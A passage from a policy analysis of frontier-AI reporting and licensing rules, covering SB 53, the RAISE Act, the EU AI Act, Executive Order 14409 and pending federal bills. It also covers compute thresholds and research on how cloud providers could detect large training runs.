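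Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million a year. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer. The legislature has to update the compute threshold under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency do so every year from 2027.

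Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes these as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights. BIS would have asked about that too, but confidentially, so it could have demanded details that might help a thief if they were published.

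SB 53 does not require advance notice of training. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and ordinarily has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state may therefore learn about a model before its release, but probably not before its training.

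New York and Illinois followed the same design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three use the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft that used the same threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that the state has already opened registration for them. New York learns from registration who the largest developers are, but not when they plan to train a model or whose machines they will use.

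Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check a developer's account of its own training, a check that BIS's quarterly reports did not provide for. But the auditor would start from the developer's records, so audits do not replace a separate report from the cloud provider.

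The revenue thresholds exempt some developers from the strictest duties. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no sales could afford many training runs above $10^{26}$ operations without being a large developer under SB 53. BIS's quarterly reporting rule would have covered the company as soon as it planned such a run.

### Notifying the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the duty most like the advance notice that the federal government abandoned. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will.

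A developer that has booked its chips and chosen the size of its model usually knows the total in advance, so on a plain reading the two weeks can begin before training does. Even a developer that waited until it crossed the threshold would have to notify fairly early in a large run. The Malaysian company in the earlier example trains at about $4.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, so it would reach the EU threshold after

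$$\frac{10^{25}}{4.4 \times 10^{19}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 2.6 \text{ days}.$$

Its notice would be due by about day 17 of a 32-day run.

The EU AI Act's notification duty has applied since August 2025. It covers developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they train it, so an American company that sells in Europe has to notify the European Commission of models it does not have to report to the US government. A Chinese company that trains on American machines and sells only in Asia does not have to notify either. The Act does not require cloud providers to report their customers' training, and it has no equivalent of the cluster reports in Biden's order.

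### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has come closest to acting on foreign cloud customers with the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683). Export control law covers sending a chip abroad or moving it from one company to another in a foreign country. It has no separate category for a foreign company that uses a chip over the internet while the chip stays in the United States, and the bill would add one.

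The bill defines "remote access" as access by a foreign person, through a network connection such as a cloud service, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In those cases, the bill would let Commerce require a license and penalize both the foreign user and the company that provided the access.

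Under the bill, renting chips to a foreign customer would remain legal until Commerce had identified a serious risk and decided which items, customers or uses to control. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as prohibiting remote access to controlled items without a license. The bill also requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, though the committees could not veto them.

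The bill could become the legal basis for a new version of section 7.308, although it sets no compute threshold, requires no cluster reports and places no automatic duty on cloud providers. Commerce can already require advance notice of an export instead of a license, and the bill would extend this power to remote access. Commerce could then require notice of foreign customers' large training runs because the runs have military value, without having to connect them to hacking. It could also start with a low threshold, such as the 758 H100s in its November 2026 rule on overseas data centers.

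Commerce would have to decide what a provider should know about its customers. The bill covers access given "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis," so a provider that carelessly failed to notice a foreign customer might break the law. The bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability, however. American subsidiaries of Chinese companies would also be a problem, as under the cloud customer rule, because they ordinarily don't count as foreign.

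The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. There is no sign that the Senate has voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

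Another Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* (S. 4456), would require licenses to export certain chips or transfer them within a foreign country. It also has sponsors from both parties. The licensing requirement applies to moving chips, so on its own it would not stop a foreign company from renting chips located in the United States.

### Executive Order 14409

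Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It brought back one part of Biden's policy, early government knowledge of the most capable models, but with a different test and on a voluntary basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to. Instead, the order directed agencies to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations by August 1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

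A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the White House postponed the signing by about two weeks after companies complained of overregulation. The final order prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, so a developer can refuse access and release the model anyway.

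Testing for hacking ability is a more direct way to find dangerous models than counting training operations. A small model that can break into hospital networks may qualify even though an enormous weather model will not. But the NSA needs a working model to test, so the government doesn't learn about a training run six months ahead, as it would have under the quarterly reporting rule. Developers can calculate their own training compute, but they can't check for themselves whether a model qualifies because the test is secret. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the framework is meant to let developers ask whether a system still under development might qualify, which partly solves this problem for companies that choose to ask.

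The order also covers biological weapons much less than Biden's did, because its test concerns cyber capabilities. It does little to help find foreign customers, because it does not require a foreign company that trains a model on American machines to offer the model for testing, or the company's cloud provider to report the model.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. On June 5, Trump also signed a national security memorandum directing officials to work with industry on securing data centers, including by sharing information and testing jointly. The memorandum did not revive the requirement that owners report the location and capacity of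 large clusters.

### The demand that Anthropic suspend a model

The administration has also gone beyond voluntary access at least once. In its July 9 brief on the order, the Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The brief does not name the model, give the date or legal basis of the demand, or specify whether Anthropic had to cut off all users or only some.

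The model may have been Mythos, but this is a guess based on Washington Technology's report that Mythos's hacking abilities had become a major driver of government discussions by June.

The legal basis is harder to guess. Executive Order 14409 is a poor candidate because it sets up a voluntary process and rules out preclearance. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, which is different from ordering a company to stop serving customers. Export controls or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might justify cutting off foreign users but would be a weak basis for cutting off Americans. Anthropic may also have complied with a request that the government could not have enforced in court.

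Whatever the basis, the demand concerned access to a finished model. The government already knew about the model, so it did not need a report on the training run to make the demand. The 2024 rules were meant for developers and customers the government did not know about.

### The accord with six companies

In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The next month, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility."

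The accord's signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and have January dates for control standards and board reviews. Google rents out computing power on a large scale, but the accord's published topics cover how companies manage their own models and do not include checks on cloud customers.

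### Federal bills on frontier models

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill with the clearest link to the 2024 thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a draft they had released in June. The House referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

The July version used the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would have had to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time they released it, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The largest developers would also have had to hire outside verifiers licensed by Commerce. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that withheld a report for a month could have owed about $30 million,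 compared with the $10,000 maximum fine for refusing to answer BIS's survey.

Large developers would also have joined a public federal registry and disclosed their ultimate owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Commerce would therefore have known who owned them, much as cloud providers were to find out who owned their foreign customers. But developers would have supplied this information themselves, so a company that hid its training would not have appeared in the registry.

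Other proposals that summer focused on stopping models. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

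By December 4, three more comprehensive proposals were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws could continue alongside them.

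The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress, had already proposed putting an AI regulator, the AI Safety Review Office, in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Hashim and colleagues mention no cluster reports or duties on cloud providers in the bill, and they don't say whether it keeps the July version's compute threshold.

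Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 has become much less voluntary in practice. They describe the bill as requiring approval for release and don't mention approval for training or, again, any role for cloud providers.

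The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a minimum standard that states could exceed. Under the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

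The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, make companies set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing power is one of the main inputs, so the center could presumably require a developer to limit the operations in its next training run. That would go far beyond the reports Biden ordered, and the center would need the developer's compute figures to check compliance. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a compute threshold, a cluster threshold or cloud customer checks in the draft. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

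Like the Remote Access Security Act, the introduced bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless they pass, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. As of early December 2026, these are the main successors to the 2024 rules.

| Measure | Threshold | Who reports | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | More than $10^{26}$ operations costing over $100 million | Developers; cluster operators on request | Developers' safety protocols before training; operators' records when the attorney general asks | No, vetoed in 2024 |
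| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers | At release; ordinarily within 15 days of a critical incident | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue | Large developers | Registration; within 72 hours of a critical incident | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than $10^{26}$ operations; audits for large developers | Developers | After safety incidents; annual audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |
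| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ operations | Developers selling in the EU | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will meet it | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | None | Nobody until Commerce writes rules | Commerce could require a license or advance notice | No, passed only by the House |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |
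| FRONTIER Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations in the July version | Developers | At release and after critical incidents in the July version | No, bill |
| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" models | Developers seeking approval | Before release | No, bill |
| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" models | Developers, with government evaluators on site | Before internal use or release | No, discussion draft |

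## 2024 to 2026: how the thresholds and cloud monitoring held up as training changed

The 2024 proposals rested on two technical assumptions: that training compute identifies the AI models a government should know about, and that a cloud provider can tell when a customer is doing a very large training run. Both are easier to test now because companies have since trained models and built clusters above the thresholds.

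### Models above the threshold

xAI's Grok-3 was the first model known to have passed $10^{26}$ operations. It came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order that set the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, about 22 times as many as GPT-4. On 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilization, that would take about 134 days, so xAI was probably training the model while BIS was still working on both rules.

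Epoch AI's list of large models, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 models above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above $10^{26}$. Epoch AI calls its figure for Opus 4, $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, speculative and thinks the true number is probably between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$. It gives no figure for some other leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

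Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is too imprecise for models near a threshold. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, were too low by that factor, the true figure would be $1.4 \times 10^{26}$. OpenAI could find the true figure in its own records, which is a good argument for asking developers directly.

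A more recent summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, as the largest known training run. The largest data center in late 2026 could perform that many operations in about ten days. Developers have very likely trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing the figures.

The best forecast is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It combines trends in spending, chip prices and the number of models released each year, and counts only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set records.

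| Scenario | Notable models above $10^{26}$ by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | about 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | about 80 | 528 |

These numbers don't include versions developers make by further training an existing model. A regulator that required a separate report on each version would receive many more reports.

### Clusters above the threshold

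When BIS published the quarterly reporting rule in the Federal Register in September 2024, the largest AI data center was xAI's Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI, it had reached the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s nine days earlier. At 16-bit precision, that is almost exactly the cluster threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second. Whether Colossus 1 was reportable therefore depended on which number format BIS meant.

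By the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's data included 22 sites with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s. Twenty were in the United States, and they had eight owners: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The other two were in China and Malaysia. If BIS had meant the faster 8-bit speed, the threshold would have been equivalent to about 51,000 H100s, and 32 sites would have met it.

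Some of these sites may not be single clusters, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. It may also have missed some clusters. A database it has since retired covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in March 2025.

BIS's 2024 estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds has held up well. The eight American owners, together with OpenAI and Anthropic, which train on large sites that other companies own, make ten. A small group built most of the new clusters, although BIS had expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced. Quarterly reports would therefore still have involved few companies, though each would have had more to report.

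The timing of reports would have been a bigger problem. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database in November 2026, has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. At 16-bit speed, it can do about $1.46 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second, roughly 15 times the threshold. If the whole site worked on one model at 40 percent utilization, it would reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 1.46 \times 10^{21}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ days}.$$

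The cloud customer rule would have given a provider 15 days to report. That deadline made some sense when the smallest reportable cluster needed about a month for a training run at the reporting threshold, but a customer with Colossus 2 could finish seven such runs before the report was due.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading cluster in 2030 would perform $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, 200 times the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued from Colossus 2's size in November 2026, a site would reach the level projected for 2030 in early 2029.

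Epoch AI makes its estimates from satellite images, building permits and company statements. The government could do the same, so it no longer needs companies' reports to find most of the largest sites. Satellite images can't show which models a company is training inside.

### The same ability with less computing

A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to get more from each operation. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had been halving about every eight months. Suppose an ability required $10^{26}$ operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023. If the same trend had continued for the 38 months to December 2026, it would now require

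$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^{38/8}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, well below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time was about five to 14 months, which gives anything from $5 \times 10^{23}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. They also measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a specific ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, may fall faster or slower.

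Epoch AI reports that the price of *using* a model with a given level of performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Cheaper chips and price competition contribute to this fall too, so it can't be converted into a rate for training.

Among models of similar age, too, more training compute doesn't always produce a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had found. Those competitors use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a large run. These experiments usually don't count toward a threshold, but they may be why a smaller model can do as well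 as a larger one.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview the day after BIS published the quarterly reporting rule. The model was one of the first widely used "reasoning" models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, developers have used much more computing power for reinforcement learning and for running finished models.

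In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. BIS's definition of training included reinforcement learning but did not say whether to count the computing used to generate the attempts. Counting it can make a model reportable that otherwise would not be.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the main training stage of a trillion-parameter model. The model then generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best 5 trillion.

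| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Main training | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Generating attempts | $2 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Training on the best attempts | $6 \times 10^{12} \times 5 \times 10^{12} = 3 \times 10^{25}$ |

The total is $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations with the attempts and $8 \times 10^{25}$ without them. An agency could avoid the ambiguity by listing what counts, but it would have to revise the list as training methods changed.

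No training threshold counts the computing used to run a finished model. A user who lets a model reason for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 uses about 100 times as much computing and may get a much better answer from the same weights. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running models as agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the computing used to run a model indicates how many copies are running and how fast they work. A government worried about thousands of copies searching for software vulnerabilities at once might learn more from the amount of computing used to run them than from the size of the training run.

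### Training across several data centers

Google had already trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several sites by the end of 2023, and OpenAI later did the same with GPT-4.5. BIS was therefore right to drop the order's single-data-center condition from the quarterly reporting rule.

Splitting a training run between two sites causes little trouble for the model threshold, because a developer can add up the operations from every site. It matters more for the order's interim test for foreign customers, because it was a realistic way to stay below the cluster threshold.

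### The argument over fixed thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute is correlated with a model's abilities and risks, and is easy to calculate in advance and to check. They thought governments should use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and not to determine, on its own, what safeguards a developer must adopt.

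Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that such thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. As evidence, Hooker cited small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which did better than the earlier Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute.

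Later evidence mostly supports Hooker's view that training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger. Efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have all weakened the connection between a model's training compute and what it can do. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as an initial filter has still worked reasonably well for identifying companies a government might want to question. The organizations with the largest clusters are, with few exceptions, the ones that build the leading models or rent machines to those that do.

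But these two uses now require opposite changes to the threshold. It has to fall to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, because developers need less compute over time to reach that ability, but it has to rise to keep covering only the leading developers, because their largest runs keep growing. A threshold fixed at $10^{26}$ operations will eventually cover hundreds of models that are far behind the leaders and still miss some smaller dangerous ones.

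A threshold that rises with the largest training run would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 235 above $10^{26}$ operations. A regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and update it every year, but it would need developers to report the size of that run. The regulator would also need another test, probably of models' abilities, to identify dangerous models below the threshold.

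### What a cloud provider can see

How well a cloud provider can recognize a large training run depends on which records it uses. Heim and colleagues sort these records by how much they reveal and how easily a customer could alter them.

| Records | What they reveal | Does the provider have them? | Can the customer distort them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
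| Network traffic and power use across the cluster | Which machines are working together, and how hard | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine, such as how busy its chips and memory are | A closer count of the operations performed | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and model settings | What the customer is actually doing | No | – |

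In 2024, a frontier training run was fairly distinctive. It used tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant rate, the machines exchanged data in regular patterns, and little data went to or from the internet. A chatbot serving millions of people would have much more internet traffic, and its workload would rise and fall during the day.

In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected this kind of data to improve their services. The i2Coalition's claim that its members couldn't monitor workloads may also be true, since the coalition represents many kinds of internet infrastructure companies, few of which rent out huge AI clusters.

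Heim and colleagues proposed that a provider first identify the few customers with enough chips for a frontier run, then ask them what they are doing and compare their answers with these records. The provider would investigate further only if the answers didn't match the records. This is much more practical than classifying every customer's work, and it doesn't require the provider to read anyone's code.

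### How accurately software recognizes training

Research before 2024 on classifying computing jobs was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using records from over 3,000 jobs on a research cluster. They warned that commercial work is more varied and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification as unsolved, especially when customers try to disguise their work.

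Three tests in 2026 showed considerable progress in detecting hidden training. One of them, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already make, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. It covered 162 workloads on nine kinds of chip. The classifier identified 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Its accuracy was only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds not in its training data.

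Even a 3 percent false-alarm rate is a problem if a provider checks every customer. Suppose the same rates apply to 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are training models. The classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10, but also about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flagged customers would not be training models. If the provider first used billing records to narrow the list to 20 customers with enough chips, 10 of them training models, it could expect fewer than one false alarm.

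Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data-center chips at a time, so their results may not carry over to a cluster of 50,000. They detected at least 99.6 percent of the training that used several chips, which suggests that size alone is not an obstacle. A more serious gap is that their list of ordinary training categories does not include reinforcement learning. A model spends much of reinforcement learning generating text, as it does when answering users, so a classifier might confuse this training with ordinary use.

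In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electricity going into a single H200 chip ten million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training from running finished models and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on models it was not trained on. An outside inspector could use this method without relying on the chip's own readings, which the operator might falsify. But it would be hard to attach such a sensor to every chip in a large data center.

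A single power meter for a whole data center would be easier to install. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for that rhythm. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

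With one false alarm in every hundred five-minute periods, a data center that never trained anything would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Combining a full day's readings works better. Kimpson and colleagues still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If the same increase held for a $69 million run, the disguised version would cost $133 million to $253 million.

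No data for this method has come from a real data center with many chips yet. The method detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger false alarms. It also depends on the chips working in step.

These tests weaken the claim that providers can't recognize training without reading customers' code. The evidence that they can is good for ordinary training by customers who aren't hiding it, which is probably the most common case. It is much weaker for reinforcement learning, for customers determined to hide their training, and for clusters as large as those the rules were meant to cover.

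### Estimating a run from chip-hours

Recognizing training doesn't tell a provider how large a run is. Heim and colleagues give an example in which a customer needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilization, to reach $10^{26}$ operations. The provider can take the chip-hours from its bills:

$$60{,}000 \times 90 \times 24 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ chip-hours}.$$

Multiplying by 3,600 seconds, the H100's 16-bit speed and the utilization gives

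$$1.3 \times 10^{8} \times 3{,}600 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.34 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}.$$

This is well above the $10^{26}$ in the example. At that speed, about 38,000 chips would have been enough. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower chip or rounded generously.

Besides the number format and the utilization, the provider has to guess what share of the chip-hours went into one model.

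| Assumption | All chip-hours on one run | Half on one run |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% utilization | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 16-bit, 50% utilization | $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 8-bit, 30% utilization | $2.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 8-bit, 50% utilization | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ |

The provider can safely conclude that the customer passed the threshold if the customer used all its chips for one run, but it may not have if half of them were answering users' questions. Network records can help tell these cases apart, because machines training the same model constantly exchange data. Readings from the chips can replace the guess about utilization. For a customer this close to the threshold, though, the provider would do best to ask how large the model is and how much data it was trained on.

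### Runs that no single provider sees

Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that when a developer splits its computing among several providers, none of them sees the total. Better measurements would not solve this problem. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also record how fast a customer is using computing, since an unusually high rate can be a warning sign even when the total is too low to report. Someone would still have to combine the providers' records to find the total. That might involve only a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

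Those same companies also use their own chips, and then no separate provider exists to report them. According to Epoch AI, Google and Meta together owned roughly a third of the world's AI computing capacity, but outsiders can't tell how much of it their AI labs use and how much goes to cloud customers or other products. It isn't clear that the labs use even half. Cloud providers' reports about their customers would not have shown the labs' share.

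## What licensing would need that the reporting rules lacked

A licensing system would let the government refuse a training run, which neither of BIS's 2024 proposals would have done. Some early supporters of reporting wanted licensing too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval systems for frontier AI, quotes Senate testimony in favor of licensing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from RAND's Jason Matheny, who had also suggested the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

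*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) describes what a license might require, but would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI work, and only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. A framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released in September 2023 was less cautious about licensing and would have created an independent body to license developers if they managed risks, tested models before release, controlled their data and reported incidents.

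The most detailed procedures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which asked BIS for faster reports in 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty between the United States, China and any countries that joined them. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for smaller runs above $10^{22}$. It aims to keep anyone from building AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks until doing so is safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

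| | What the 2024 proposals had | What a license would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Power to demand information; power to bar foreign customers linked to hacking | Power to refuse a training run |
| Unit | Runs and clusters above a threshold, with the threshold for foreign customers left open | A rule for what counts as one run and who must hold the license |
| Detection | Reports from developers, cluster owners and cloud providers | Independent records of where the chips are |
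| Verification | Certifications and follow-up questions | Inspections |
| Suspension | Suspension of resellers that failed to report | Power to halt a run quickly |
| Staff | BIS's survey and enforcement offices | Engineers who can judge an application |
| Durability | An executive order | A statute that officials can't easily set aside |

### The power to refuse

The largest gap was the legal authority to license American developers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government collect information, but nothing in BIS's account of it suggests a power to forbid training, so Congress would have to create that power.

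The government was closer to having this power over foreign customers. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) often ban a transaction and then license exceptions. A president could have tried the same with large training runs on rented American machines. Biden instead told Commerce to collect reports. The national emergency he relied on concerned hacking, which would have been an awkward basis for refusing a company that only wanted to train a chatbot. The 2024 proposal's special measures came closest to refusal. Morrison Foerster describes them as a power to bar or limit foreign users' access, but they required a record of abuse.

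### What the license would cover

Blumenthal and Hawley mostly used examples to define which models would need a license. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes their wording, which covers "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the $10^{26}$ operations that made a run reportable under Biden's order, and training a facial recognition model can take far fewer. A compute threshold low enough to cover both would also cover a huge number of harmless models.

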